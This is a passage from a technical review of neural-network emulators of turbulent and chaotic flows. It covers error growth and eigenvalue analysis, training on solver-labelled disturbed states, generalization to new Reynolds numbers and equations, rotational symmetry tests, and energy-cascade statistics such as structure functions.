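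A U-Net that used one past frame predicted the overall frequency of events to within 0.42% of the DNS value. But its overpredictions and underpredictions, added up separately, each came to about 41% of the true frequency. If one starting state leads to an event 8% of the time and another never does, an emulator that swaps the two gets the total exactly right and is wrong about both. For the other emulators, overpredictions and underpredictions together came to between 73% and 114% of the true frequency. Solving the true equations on a 64 by 64 grid gave about 15%, so neither chaos nor modest resolution makes errors this large unavoidable.

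For example, in the DNS, some of the 256 neighbours of one starting state developed a vortex that stayed extreme from step 90 to step 100, and others never did. Ten of the eleven emulator configurations predicted no event in the first group. The eleventh, a U-Net that predicts four frames at once, predicted the event in every flow in the first group but also 70% of the time in the second, so it had mostly learned to predict a vortex whichever neighbour it started from.

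Lost accuracy explains part of this. By step 80 the eleven configurations had typical errors of 63% to 111% of the size of the field, so they were no longer following the individual flows. The flows were still predictable from the equations, since the solver on the coarse grid had an error of 1%.

The emulators also made errors in the vortices they did predict. In another case, AFNO kept a vortex nearly round while the real one stretched, and DPOT kept one stretched after the real one had become rounder. Several vortices turned too fast or too slowly, even when their peak strength was about right. In the equations, the surrounding flow determines how a vortex stretches and turns, so a plausible-looking vortex with the wrong shape is a sign that the emulator has the interaction wrong.

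Li and colleagues list two main limits. They tested only one two-dimensional flow, and their diagnostics show how the emulators go wrong but not which features of the design or training are responsible. The first limit makes the results less general, but the failures still count against the emulators because Kolmogorov flow is among the easiest turbulent flows to emulate.

### Predicting error growth from one eigenvalue

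The tests so far need thousands of solver runs. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, looked for a number that would predict error growth from the trained network alone. Their test system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional equation with chaotic solutions:

$$\partial_t u+u\,\partial_x u+\partial_{xx}u+\partial_{xxxx}u=0.$$

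Without the advection term, a small wave with wavenumber $k$ grows at the rate $k^2-k^4$. Long waves therefore grow, at up to 0.25 per unit of time, and short waves die out extremely fast. Advection carries energy from the long waves to the short ones.

If the emulator's error is small, it follows $e_{k+1}\approx\varepsilon_k+N e_k$. Training controls $\varepsilon_k$, but nothing in the usual loss controls $N$. Ainslie and colleagues take $a$, the magnitude of $N$'s largest eigenvalue, as the factor by which each step multiplies existing error. If the one-step error stays about the same size, $\varepsilon$, the total after $k$ steps is the geometric sum

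$$\varepsilon\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{k-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{a^k-1}{a-1}.$$

They trained 29 models, nearly all with a time step of 0.001. Two were direct-step models, which output the next state. The other 27 output a rate of change, and a standard numerical formula then advanced the state. The table applies the geometric sum to four of them and to the linear part of the equation.

| | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate per unit of time | Error after 100 steps, in one-step errors |
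|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, linear part | 1.00025 | 0.25 | 101 |
| Fully connected network, rate of change | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 101 |
| FNO, rate of change | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 101 |
| Fully connected network, direct step | 1.0493 | 48 | about 2,500 |
| FNO, direct step | 1.0620 | 60 | about 6,600 |

With an eigenvalue of 1.05, a disturbance grows by 5% per step, and this growth compounds over the thousand steps in each unit of time. The direct-step models amplified disturbances about 500 times as fast as the real system does, and their forecasts failed within a few tens to a few hundred steps. The other 27 models had growth rates of at most 0.34, the same order of magnitude as the true system's.

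The eigenvalue clearly separates the two groups, but it is a much weaker guide to error within the larger one. After ten steps, a fully connected network with an eigenvalue of 1.00001 had 40 times the error of an FNO with an eigenvalue of 1.00021. At that stage amplification changes the total error by only about 0.1%, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the one-step error. Ainslie and colleagues make the same point and add that growth also depends on the direction of the error, because a large eigenvalue matters only if the error has a component along the pattern associated with that eigenvalue.

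An eigenvalue near 1 is also weak evidence that a network has learned the equation. A model that computes $u+\Delta t\times(\text{learned rate})$ has the Jacobian $I+\Delta t\,B$, where $B$ is the Jacobian of the learned rate. With $\Delta t=0.001$, its eigenvalues are close to 1 for any moderate $B$, whether or not $B$ is correct. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that the two models they examined in detail had growth rates within a factor of 1.5 of the linear value. But across all 27 models, the growth rates range from 0.004 to 0.34, so not every stable model matched that well.

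### Stability from a derivative that is too smooth

The same study attributes the stability of the 27 models to an error in what they learned. The rate of change they predict responds far too little to changes in the short waves. On a grid with 1,024 points, the shortest wave has $k\approx32$, so $\Delta t\,k^4$ is about 1,070. With the exact equation, the simplest numerical formula would multiply that wave by about $1-1070$ at every step, and the simulation would blow up at once. The networks used the same formula and remained stable because their quantity corresponding to 1,070 was about 0.001, a million times smaller.

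An emulator should remove such a wave almost completely in one step. At the linear decay rate, about four-fifths of the waves on this grid should lose at least 63% of their amplitude each step, but the networks left them nearly unchanged. Ainslie and colleagues conclude that the near-neutral eigenvalues reflect the smoothness of the learned rate, which also makes the networks poor at short waves. After 100 steps, the amplitude of short waves in each of the 29 models was typically at least eight orders of magnitude above its true value. Because the true value is minute, even this large relative error barely changes the loss.

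These models are stable for a reason unrelated to the equation's own stability. A conventional solver handles the fast decay of short waves by taking much smaller steps or using an implicit formula. The networks avoid this difficulty because they did not learn the decay, so they cannot remove the small-scale errors they keep making.

A perfectly stable emulator would also be wrong, because chaotic systems amplify some disturbances. A faithful emulator therefore needs at least one eigenvalue above 1 in the long run. The researchers note that an emulator without such an eigenvalue would smooth its forecasts too much.

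### Errors that grow although every eigenvalue is below 1

Eigenvalues describe growth over many steps, and much can happen before that. Take a Jacobian with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8:

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

An error that starts as $(0,1)$ grows to 5.4 times its size after six steps and takes 29 steps to fall below where it started. This temporary growth is possible when the patterns belonging to the eigenvalues are not perpendicular, a property called non-normality. The Jacobian also changes as the flow moves, which allows worse. The matrices

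$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

have no eigenvalue except 0.5, so either one used repeatedly makes every error vanish. Alternating them multiplies an error by about 4.5 every two steps, without end.

Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that much of the drift in long rollouts comes from the temporary growth of small errors. They add one training penalty that pushes the Jacobian of a network's internal layers towards normality, and another that pushes successive Jacobians to give the same product in either order. They trained networks on 200 steps of a single travelling wave and ran them for up to 5,000 steps, including from initial conditions with three interacting waves, which were not in the training set. Networks trained with the penalties stayed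 realistic for thousands of steps where ordinary ones diverged, but were slightly less accurate over the first few steps.

Better rollouts don't mean that an emulator responds to disturbances more faithfully. Real flows also have non-normal Jacobians. Wang and colleagues point out that linearly stable systems can amplify disturbances temporarily, which standard eigenvalue analysis misses. A penalty on all temporary growth could suppress real growth as well as false growth. Pervez and Locatello apply their penalty to internal layers, which need not respond like the flow itself, so it is unclear how much physical growth it removes.

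This matters less for models that output a rate of change. Ainslie and colleagues show that the Jacobians of these models depart from normality only by an amount proportional to $\Delta t^2$, which is tiny at a step of 0.001. The departure is not guaranteed to be this small in direct-step models.

### Giving disturbed states their own futures

The most direct remedy is to train the network on what the flow does from disturbed states. Dai and colleagues did this in a turbulence experiment and raised the median time to failure from 21 steps to 721. Their method differs from older remedies mainly in the training target it assigns to each disturbed state.

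Write $x$ for a state on a training trajectory, $\tilde x$ for a disturbed version of it and $S$ for one step of the DNS. Training with added noise and most forms of rollout training teach the network to map $\tilde x$ to $S(x)$, the future of the undisturbed flow. The correct target is $S(\tilde x)$, which differs from $S(x)$ by what the disturbance becomes after one step. For random small-scale noise the difference is fairly small, because the simulation removes more than half of the noise. For disturbances shaped like the network's own errors, which lie mostly at large scales, the simulation keeps 94% of the disturbance after one step. The label is then wrong by nearly the whole disturbance, so the network does not learn how such disturbances evolve, as it is supposed to.

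Dai and colleagues ran the DNS once from each of 242 chosen states and used the results as labels. The table compares this training with other kinds. The amplification columns show how one step changes a tiny disturbance, both in the worst direction the researchers could find and for random small-scale noise. Each row is a single run, so the ordinary U-Net's 13 steps differ from its median of 21.

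| Training | Worst direction | Random small-scale noise | Steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step training | 2.86 | 1.04 | 13 |
| Noise added to inputs | 2.61 | 1.03 | 29 |
| Four-step rollout training | 1.16 | 1.03 | 259 |
| Solver-labelled states | 1.01 | 1.01 | 721 |
| DNS itself | 1.036 | 0.417 | Does not fail |

Networks with higher worst-case amplification generally failed sooner. Across the seven kinds of training for which amplification was measured, its rank correlation with time to failure was −0.93. One-step error did not track time to failure closely. The network that lasted longest had the worst one-step validation loss among the U-Nets, 1.7 times that of the ordinary U-Net.

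The rate at which forecasts separate also improved. Nearby flows in the simulation separate by a factor of $e$ in about 1.15 large-eddy turnover times. In one test with eight slightly different starts, the ordinary U-Net's forecasts took about 10 turnover times to separate by that much. Solver-labelled training reduced this to 1.6 and rollout training to 1.1, close to the true value. But the network with rollout training then blew up, so matching the separation rate did not ensure that it behaved correctly in other ways. The same was true of the emulators of Kolmogorov flow whose forecasts separated at the right rate but along the wrong patterns.

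The choice of states strongly affected when the network failed. With only states from the network's own rollouts, the energy stayed in its normal range for 674 steps, but the flow stopped moving at step 86. Adding states found by searching for the network's weak points delayed the freeze to step 139, and adding states perturbed along directions chosen with the DNS prevented it. Without the network's own rollout states, failure came earlier, at step 54. The method worked less well on an FNO, which still froze, but at step 35 instead of step 17.

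Ordinary training therefore does not fully determine how an emulator responds to a disturbance, either along the attractor or away from it. Along the attractor, the data constrain the response only as finely as the training trajectories sample the attractor, and the Kolmogorov-flow ensembles suggest that 416 trajectories were too few for most designs to get the directions of the response right. Away from the attractor, the data barely constrain the response, as the interpolation view holds. An emulator can fail in either case without failing in the other, and a low one-step error rules out neither failure.

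The 242 solver-labelled states were enough to supply some of the missing information. A velocity field in this experiment contains more than six million numbers, so 242 examples cannot teach the response to each possible disturbance separately. The network must have extended the correction to directions it never saw, which a lookup table could not do. The transfer was incomplete, because the finished network did not damp small-scale noise at all, although the DNS damps it strongly and 22 of the 242 states contained it. The network's flows lasted 721 steps, with an enstrophy (a measure of small-scale spin) more than seven times too high.

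## Whether predictions hold at new Reynolds numbers, forcings and initial states

Changing the viscosity or the force changes the governing equation as well as the flow, whereas disturbing the starting state changes only the flow. Predicting correctly after the equation changes is level 4, the hardest of the four levels, and an emulator can fail at it for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

### What a fair test needs

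An emulator can't adjust to a new viscosity unless it receives the viscosity or can infer it from past states. In the heat equation example, a wave with $k=8$ keeps 52.7% of its amplitude per step when $\nu=0.01$ and 27.8% when $\nu=0.02$, and a single state of the wave isn't enough to determine the viscosity. Two successive amplitudes, $a_0$ and $a_1$, are enough to predict the next one, which is $a_1^2/a_0$ at any viscosity. But a network learns to use past states this way only if the training flows differ in viscosity. The networks in Shi's retrieval comparison received ten past frames, but every training flow had the same viscosity, so fitting the training data didn't require inferring it.

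Past states are also uninformative until friction has had time to act on them. Saberi, França and colleagues (2026) met both conditions in *Failure Modes and Data-Efficient Remedies for Transformer-Based Prediction of Viscoplastic Flows*. They simulated straight-channel flows of Bingham fluids, which, like toothpaste, flow only where the stress exceeds a threshold. Their transformer predicts the final steady flow from five early velocity fields, without receiving the Reynolds number or the Bingham number $Bi$, which measures the threshold. All the flows start from rest under the same pressure gradient, so how they speed up depends on both numbers.

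The equation provides another check on the study's network. The steady velocity equals $Re$ times a profile whose shape depends only on $Bi/Re$, so two steady flows with the same ratio differ only in speed. An emulator that had learned this would make the same percentage error on both. With five training cases per Reynolds number, the network's error at $Bi/Re=2.4$ was 0.4% at $Re=1$ and 7.2% at $Re=0.01$, and at $Bi/Re=7.2$ it was 21.8% and 46.4%. All four cases lie inside the trained range. At $Re=0.01$ the flow had already settled by the fifth input field, so copying that field would have given a nearly exact prediction. Training on the logarithm of the velocity cut the average error to about 1%, which suggests that the network's errors came mainly from very small numbers.

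Predicting flows at values between the trained ones is interpolation, which is much easier than extrapolating beyond them. Results also depend on whether the network first trains on the new regime. A zero-shot test uses the network without further training. Fine-tuning trains it briefly on a few flows from the new regime, so the error afterwards measures how quickly the network learns rather than what it had already learned. Saberi and colleagues reduced their extrapolation errors by adding a few training cases from the missing regimes. This is a useful remedy, but it turns the test into one of interpolation.

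An emulator's error may be larger at a new Reynolds number because the flow there is harder to predict, rather than because the emulator generalizes poorly. The best references for judging that error are an emulator trained in the new regime and a numerical solver on an equally coarse grid.

### Emulators that receive the equation's parameters

*Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation* gives its emulator one parameter, which rescales and shifts the activity of the internal layers. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, this parameter is the domain length $L$. The researchers trained the emulator on 5,000 snapshots at $L=22$, then on 500 at each of six lengths from 36 to 200. At $L=56$ and $L=144$, two lengths not used in training, it followed the solver for about seven Lyapunov times, as long as it did at $L=22$. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes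 to grow by a factor of $e$.

This is a mild test, because $L$ doesn't appear in the equation. A longer domain has room for more waves, but the rule at each point stays the same. The researchers also kept the grid spacing at about 0.4, so the discretized rule stayed the same too. A network that had learned a purely local rule at $L=22$ should therefore have worked on any longer domain without further training.

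An FNO in the same study failed at $L=200$ even though its training set included that length. It had learned multipliers for only 28 waves, but about 31 waves grow by themselves at $L=200$. At $L=144$, where about 23 waves grow, its forecasts looked realistic. The failure at $L=200$ came from the network's design, but a researcher testing a new parameter value could easily mistake such a failure for a failure to learn the equation.

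The second system is beta-plane turbulence, a two-dimensional model of a rotating planet's atmosphere in which eddies organise the wind into east–west jets. The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly the effect of rotation changes with latitude, and affects how many jets form and how often they merge. The researchers trained the emulator at nine evenly spaced values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 2.7. The test values, such as 0.45 and 1.35, lie halfway between these, and the researchers describe the result as interpolation. At $\beta=1.35$, the emulator's distribution of the time until two jets merge closely matched the solver's. The joint statistics of the wind and its rate of change matched less well as $\beta$ increased.

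This emulator can probably only interpolate. It predicts only the wind averaged along each latitude, and the equation for that average does not contain $\beta$. The parameter affects the average wind through the eddies, which the emulator never receives as input, so the network has to learn this effect entirely from examples. This is a coarse-grained system in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' sense, with an extra input.

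Zhu, Raccuglia and Brenner (2025), in *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators*, supply the whole equation instead of one parameter. They write a one-dimensional equation as

$$\partial_t u=c_1u+c_2u^2+c_3\,\partial_xu+c_4\,u\,\partial_xu+c_5\,\partial_{xx}u+c_6\,\partial_{xxx}u+c_7\,\partial_{xxxx}u,$$

and give the network the seven coefficients along with the present state. They trained four networks of different design on four equations:

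| Training equation | Non-zero coefficients and their ranges |
|---|---|
| Korteweg–de Vries (travelling waves) | $c_4$ from −2 to −1, $c_6$ from −20 to −7, $c_7$ from −9 to −3 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | $c_4$ from −2 to −1, $c_5$ from −2 to −0.5, $c_7$ from −27 to −12 |
| Fisher (growth and spreading) | $c_1$ from 0.01 to 0.05, $c_2=-c_1$, $c_5$ from 0.2 to 5 |
| Advection–diffusion | $c_3$ from −4 to 4, $c_5$ from 2 to 8 |

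Errors stayed low for dispersion coefficients ($c_6$) and damping coefficients ($c_7$) well outside these ranges. The Burgers equation, in which only $c_4$ and $c_5$ are non-zero, was the harder test. All four networks gave stable and accurate zero-shot forecasts for 200 steps, four times the length of the training simulations. Smaller emulators from Köhler's benchmark, each specialised in one equation, accumulated errors quickly.

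This test requires extrapolation. Every training equation with the nonlinear term $u\,\partial_xu$ also had fourth-order damping, which the Burgers equation lacks, so no average of the training equations gives it. The networks also had to use $c_5$ correctly, since a positive $c_5$ smooths the waves, while the negative $c_5$ in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation makes them grow. A network can manage this if it has learned what each term does. Over a short enough step,

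$$u(t+\Delta t)\approx u+\Delta t\,(c_1u+c_2u^2+\dots+c_7\,\partial_{xxxx}u),$$

so the terms' effects simply add up, and a new equation is a new sum of familiar effects.

For two of the four networks, Zhu and colleagues go too far in interpreting the result as evidence of a compositional understanding of the physics. The most accurate network corrects the output of a coarse numerical solver, which in the Burgers test already solves the Burgers equation. Another receives $u\,\partial_xu$ and the spatial derivatives as inputs. The other two receive only the state and the coefficients, so their success is better evidence. An AI system wrote and revised the code for all four, but it chose between versions only by their scores on the training equations, so it could not have selected networks for doing well on Burgers.

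The step from here to Navier–Stokes is large, because all seven terms are local and one-dimensional, and none of them corresponds to pressure.

### Starting states unlike the training data

Simulations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation begin with small random waves that grow into chaos, and the training data for these emulators leave out this phase. In an appendix, *Conditioning on PDE Parameters* tests emulators trained only on chaotic states at $L=56$ by starting them from such waves. An FNO and a simple fully connected network both reproduced the growth into chaos. They also forecast a chaotic flow settling into a regular pattern, and changes in the number of peaks that the training data did not contain.

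The fully connected network is the more informative case because it has no local filters that could apply a rule learned in one place to another. This result counts against a strict form of the interpolation view, in which an emulator has no reliable response away from the attractor. But small waves may be only a mild departure from the training data. The chaotic states take values on both sides of zero, so a nearly flat state lies in the middle of their range, although the flow rarely or never visits it. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a single lobe of the Lorenz attractor, which did not surround the test states, and those networks did badly outside that lobe.

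### Higher Reynolds numbers and stronger forces

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) report the most systematic test at new Reynolds numbers in *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning*. They trained their model, OmniFluids, on the governing equations rather than on simulations, using random forces, random starting fields and Reynolds numbers from 500 to 2,500. The network takes the viscosity and the force as inputs and uses them to blend several sets of weights into one set for the task. It forecasts two-dimensional flows on a 128 by 128 grid for ten steps of one time unit each.

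The researchers tested the emulator on the new regime without further training, and again after fine-tuning it on ten simulated flows from that regime. The errors below are fractions of the size of the vorticity field, averaged over the forecast and ten test flows. A forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

| Test | Zero-shot error | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $Re=8{,}000$ | 0.30 | 0.21 |
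| $Re=12{,}000$ | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| $Re=16{,}000$ | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| $Re=20{,}000$ | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| $Re=4{,}000$, force amplitude 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| $Re=4{,}000$, force amplitude 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| $Re=4{,}000$, force amplitude 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| $Re=4{,}000$, force amplitude 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The errors rose smoothly in both tests, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear point of failure. The zero-shot forecasts got the large vortices roughly right but distorted the vortex cores and either blurred the fine detail or filled it with noise.

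The force test combines a sinusoidal force that never occurred in training with a Reynolds number above the trained range, so it is not separate from the Reynolds number test. Making the force stronger also amounts to raising the Reynolds number further. By the scaling rule in Gawędzki's notes, with $s=1$ and $\tau=2$, a flow at $Re=4{,}000$ with force amplitude 0.4 is the same as a flow at $Re=8{,}000$ with amplitude 0.1, except that the first runs twice as fast, so ten time units of the first cover as much motion as twenty of the second.

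Fine-tuning cut the errors by 55–60% in the force test but by only 30–36% in the Reynolds number test. This is plausibly because a network can easily learn a single new force pattern from ten flows, whereas a higher Reynolds number produces smaller eddies that a 128 by 128 grid cannot represent. The effect of those missing eddies on the large ones changes with the Reynolds number, so even a network that handled viscosity perfectly would have to relearn that effect.

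A coarse solver has the same problem, so it is the right reference. At $Re=4{,}000$, Zhang and colleagues found that a conventional solver with 100 grid points in each direction was at least as accurate as the fine-tuned network, while one with 96 was not. The network was therefore about as accurate as a moderately coarse solver, but the network ran 21 times as fast. The sweep up to $Re=20{,}000$ lacks this comparison, so some of the rise from 0.30 to 0.44 may come from the grid.

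Other evidence suggests that the network uses viscosity correctly, at least approximately. In a test on a single flow, the researchers gave it two states and adjusted the viscosity input until its forecast from the first state matched the second. The viscosity they recovered was within about 3% of the true value, even with 10% noise in the data. If the network had responded wrongly to viscosity, the best match would have been at the wrong value.

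Zhang and colleagues also compared OmniFluids with the pretrained model DPOT after fine-tuning both on the same few flows. DPOT adapted moderately well to the new regime but got the positions and strengths of vortices wrong. Broad pretraining helped it adapt but did not give it a rule that carried over to the new viscosity. A copy of the OmniFluids network pretrained on 2,000 simulations did as well as the original at $Re=2{,}000$, inside the trained range, but worse at $Re=4{,}000$, outside it (an error of 0.154 against 0.132).

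### Why lower Reynolds numbers can be harder

Kavane, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *ChannelFlow-Tools*, found that their networks extrapolated worse to lower Reynolds numbers than to higher ones, even though turbulence becomes more complicated as the Reynolds number rises. The networks predict the time-averaged flow around an obstacle in a three-dimensional channel from the obstacle's shape and the Reynolds number, and were trained on Reynolds numbers from 3,000 to 8,000. In the obstacle's wake, errors at 2,000 and below were 1.3 to 1.7 times those inside the trained range, while errors at 9,000 and above rose by less. Chaos can't explain either increase, because the networks predict an average flow rather than a trajectory.

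Kavane and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to flow structures at low Reynolds numbers that differ more from the training flows. The Navier–Stokes equations also suggest a larger difference at low Reynolds numbers. The network receives the Reynolds number divided by 10,000, so 1,000 and 10,000 are equally far from the trained range as inputs. But the equations depend on the viscosity, which is proportional to $1/Re$ for a fixed speed and size. At $Re=1{,}000$ the viscosity is three times the largest in training, while at $Re=10{,}000$ it is only a fifth below the smallest. Measured drag also changes more at low Reynolds numbers. In the experiments that Kavane and colleagues used to check their solver, a sphere's drag coefficient falls from 1.08 to 0.55 as the channel Reynolds number rises from 600 to 3,000, but only from 0.47 to 0.43 between 6,000 and 12,000.

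The networks also did worse on every family of obstacle shapes left out of training, such as rings or wedges. The researchers trained each network only once, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

Kacmaz, Huerta and Haas (2025) report a much larger failure at low Reynolds number in *Resolving Turbulent Magnetohydrodynamics*, for a fluid that conducts electricity and interacts with a magnetic field. Their emulator is an FNO with a physics penalty, followed by a diffusion model that adds fine detail. They trained a separate emulator for each Reynolds number. The one trained at $Re=1000$ had an error of 0.10 there and more than 0.85 at $Re=100$. They conclude that very different regimes need their own models.

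The test can't show what the emulator learned, because the emulator receives only the starting fields, which come from the same random distribution at every Reynolds number. A perfect solver with its viscosity fixed at the $Re=1000$ value would also have failed. By the end of the simulation, viscosity reduces the amplitude of a wave with two cycles across the box by 15% at $Re=1000$ and by 79% at $Re=100$.

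The FNO stage alone had an error of about 0.40 at $Re=900$, compared with 0.25 at $Re=1000$. The full emulator's error at $Re=900$ was only about 0.13, mostly because the flows at the two Reynolds numbers are similar. Kacmaz and colleagues credit the diffusion model with correcting for the change in Reynolds number, but nothing in either stage's input indicates that change, so the emulator produces the same forecasts for both.

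### Smooth growth and sudden failure

The errors grew smoothly when the network received the new parameter and the equation changed only a little. In the OmniFluids tests, for example, raising the Reynolds number above the trained range changed the friction term little. In one time unit, a wave with 20 cycles across the box keeps 45% of its amplitude at $Re=500$ and 85% at $Re=2{,}500$, the two ends of the trained range. It keeps 98% at $Re=20{,}000$ and would keep only 2% at $Re=100$. The friction term approaches zero as the Reynolds number rises, but grows without limit as the Reynolds number falls toward zero. The flow can still change a lot at high Reynolds numbers because weak friction lets smaller eddies survive, but the large vortices change much less over ten time units.

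Smooth error growth fits both the view that emulators learn the governing dynamics and the view that they interpolate. An emulator that has learned each term approximately should have larger errors as the equation changes more, while one that interpolates should have larger errors as the flows look less like those in training. A new viscosity changes both the equation and the flows, so these sweeps can't separate the two views. The Burgers test separates them better because its terms were familiar but their combination was new, and its result favours the view that emulators learn the governing dynamics. On the coarse-graining view, errors should grow even in a network that receives the exact viscosity, because the effect of the unresolved eddies changes too. The partial recovery of OmniFluids after fine-tuning fits this, but comparison with a solver on the same grid at $Re=20{,}000$ would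 show how much of the error remains to be explained.

The sudden failures are weaker evidence about the three views than they seem, because the magnetohydrodynamic emulator was not given the Reynolds number and the FNO at $L=200$ lacked multipliers for some of the growing waves. A collapse would be strong evidence against a learned equation if the network received the right parameter, had the capacity to represent the flow, and faced only a small change in the equation. None of these studies reports such a collapse, but they tested Reynolds numbers only up to eight times the highest in training.

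### Rotated coordinate frames

Some changes leave the physics completely alone. The Navier–Stokes equations have no preferred direction, so if $v(x,t)$ is a solution, then for any rotation $R$, so is $R\,v(R^{-1}x,t)$, provided the force and any walls turn too. Rotating a flow is only a change of coordinates. The correct answer for the rotated input is the rotated answer to the original, so the experimenter doesn't need a new simulation. A network $f$ passes the test if

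$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every rotation $g$, a property called equivariance. The difference between the two sides measures the failure, even for flows whose true solution is unknown.

McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, applied this test to super-resolution networks, which fill in the fine detail of a coarse velocity field, here on a grid four times finer in each direction. They used the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, because these move grid points exactly onto other grid points and so add no interpolation error. The training data came from turbulent channel flow, either near the wall, where the eddies have strongly preferred directions, or in the middle, where the preference is weaker. Although the flow is not symmetric, the rule relating its coarse and fine parts shouldn't depend on how the axes are labeled.

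An ordinary convolutional network trained on data from near the wall violated rotational symmetry five times as much as one trained on data from the middle of the flow. The violation shrank as the amount of data grew, and shrank faster with data from the middle. McConkey and colleagues call this implicit data augmentation. Turbulence contains eddies in many orientations, so the training data already include many rotated versions of similar structures. The network learns the symmetry to the extent that it is present in the training flow. That fits the interpolation view better than the view that the network has learned the governing equations, which are equally symmetric near the wall and in the middle.

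They then compared the ordinary network with a copy trained on randomly rotated examples and with a network whose design guarantees the symmetry. The table gives the average error in thousandths of the channel's mean speed. The Reynolds numbers are based on friction at the wall, and the training flow was at 1,000.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary network | Rotated examples | Built-in symmetry |
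|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Near wall | Middle | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Near wall | Near wall | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle | Near wall | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Middle | Middle, $Re=5{,}200$ | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Near wall | Near wall, $Re=5{,}200$ | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The network with built-in symmetry had the lowest error or tied for it in every row, with about a seventh as many weights. These results only weakly support McConkey and colleagues' conclusion that networks that respect the symmetry better also generalise better to new flows, and hardly support their claim that the advantage grows as the test flow departs from the training flow. For networks trained in the middle, built-in symmetry cut the error by 16% on the same flow, 10% near the wall and 3% at the higher Reynolds number.

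When the ordinary network trained in the middle was tested near the wall, its error rose from 1.9 to 6.1. Most of that increase came from the flow being harder to predict there rather than from a failure to generalise, since a network trained near the wall still had an error of 5.7. These two causes can't be separated in the last two rows because there is no network trained at $Re=5{,}200$ for comparison.

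A symmetry test is also a weak requirement, because a network that returned its input unchanged would pass it perfectly without predicting anything. Failing is more informative, because it proves that the network depends on a preferred direction that isn't in the equations. Rotating a flow doesn't change the size of its eddies, so even perfect symmetry under all 24 rotations doesn't help a network predict the smaller eddies that appear at a higher Reynolds number.

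## Whether large and small scales stay consistent with each other

An emulator can handle rotations perfectly and still get the relation between large and small eddies wrong. In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a steady average rate, and the Navier–Stokes equations determine how. Researchers can check this energy transfer in an emulator's output without following individual trajectories, so the test still works after chaos has made individual forecasts unreliable.

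### What the energy spectrum leaves out

Most studies of emulators compare energy spectra, which don't show how the eddies are arranged or whether energy moves between them.

It is easy to make a field with the energy spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence without any fluid dynamics. One method is to give each wave that fits in a periodic box an independent Gaussian amplitude, with variances chosen so that the spectrum follows the $k^{-5/3}$ law, then keep only the incompressible part of each amplitude and add the waves up. The resulting Gaussian random field has no coherent vortices, and on average it transfers no energy between scales.

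The lack of transfer follows from a symmetry. The energy at wavenumber $k$ changes at the rate

$$\partial_t E(k)=T(k)-2\nu k^2E(k)+F(k),$$

where $T(k)$ is the energy that waves of wavenumber $k$ gain from all the others, the middle term is the loss to friction, and $F(k)$ is the energy supplied by the force. $T(k)$ comes from multiplying the velocity by the advection term, so it is a product of three velocities, and reversing every velocity changes its sign. In the Gaussian field, a velocity pattern and its reverse are equally likely, so $T(k)$ averages to zero at every $k$. A solver that starts from such a field has to build up the transfer before any cascade appears.

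Structure functions can detect what the spectrum misses. Take two points a distance $r$ apart, and let $\delta_r v$ be the difference between their velocities along the line that joins them. The structure function of order $p$ is the average

$$S_p(r)=\langle(\delta_r v)^p\rangle.$$

The second-order function carries essentially the same information as the spectrum, and a $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum corresponds to $S_2\propto r^{2/3}$. The third-order function adds the transfer of energy. Kolmogorov derived its value from the Navier–Stokes equations in 1941, for turbulence whose statistics are the same at every point and in every direction:

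$$S_3(r)=-\tfrac45\,\varepsilon r.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the energy per unit mass that friction removes per unit time. This 4/5 law has no adjustable constant and holds at distances well below the size of the stirring and well above the size at which friction acts. In the Gaussian field $S_3$ is zero. In real turbulence $S_2$ is about $2(\varepsilon r)^{2/3}$, so $S_3/S_2^{3/2}$ is only about −0.28. An emulator could lose this modest asymmetry without any obvious change in pictures of the flow.

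The energy flux $\Pi(k) = -\int_0^k T(k')\,dk'$ is the rate at which energy passes from wavenumbers below $k$ to those above it. In steady three-dimensional turbulence, it equals $\varepsilon$ throughout the range between stirring and friction. In two-dimensional turbulence stirred at small scales, energy moves towards larger eddies instead, but the spectrum at scales larger than the stirring is again close to $k^{-5/3}$, so two flows can have the same spectrum and opposite fluxes.

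Intermittency is the concentration of intense motion in small, rare patches. The usual measure is the flatness, $S_4/S_2^2$, which is 3 for a Gaussian field. If turbulence looked the same at every scale, $S_p$ would be proportional to $r^{p/3}$ and the flatness would not depend on $r$. Measurements give exponents of about 0.70 for $S_2$ and 1.28 for $S_4$, so the flatness scales as $r^{-0.12}$ and slightly more than doubles when $r$ shrinks a thousandfold. Extreme events depart much further from Gaussian statistics. Biferale and Buzzicotti show a simulation in which fluid particle accelerations reach 50 to 60 standard deviations, whereas a Gaussian variable exceeds ten standard deviations less than once in $10^{22}$ samples.

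| Measure | Gaussian field | 3D turbulence | 2D turbulence stirred at small scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | $k^{-5/3}$ | Close to $k^{-5/3}$ | Close to $k^{-5/3}$ |
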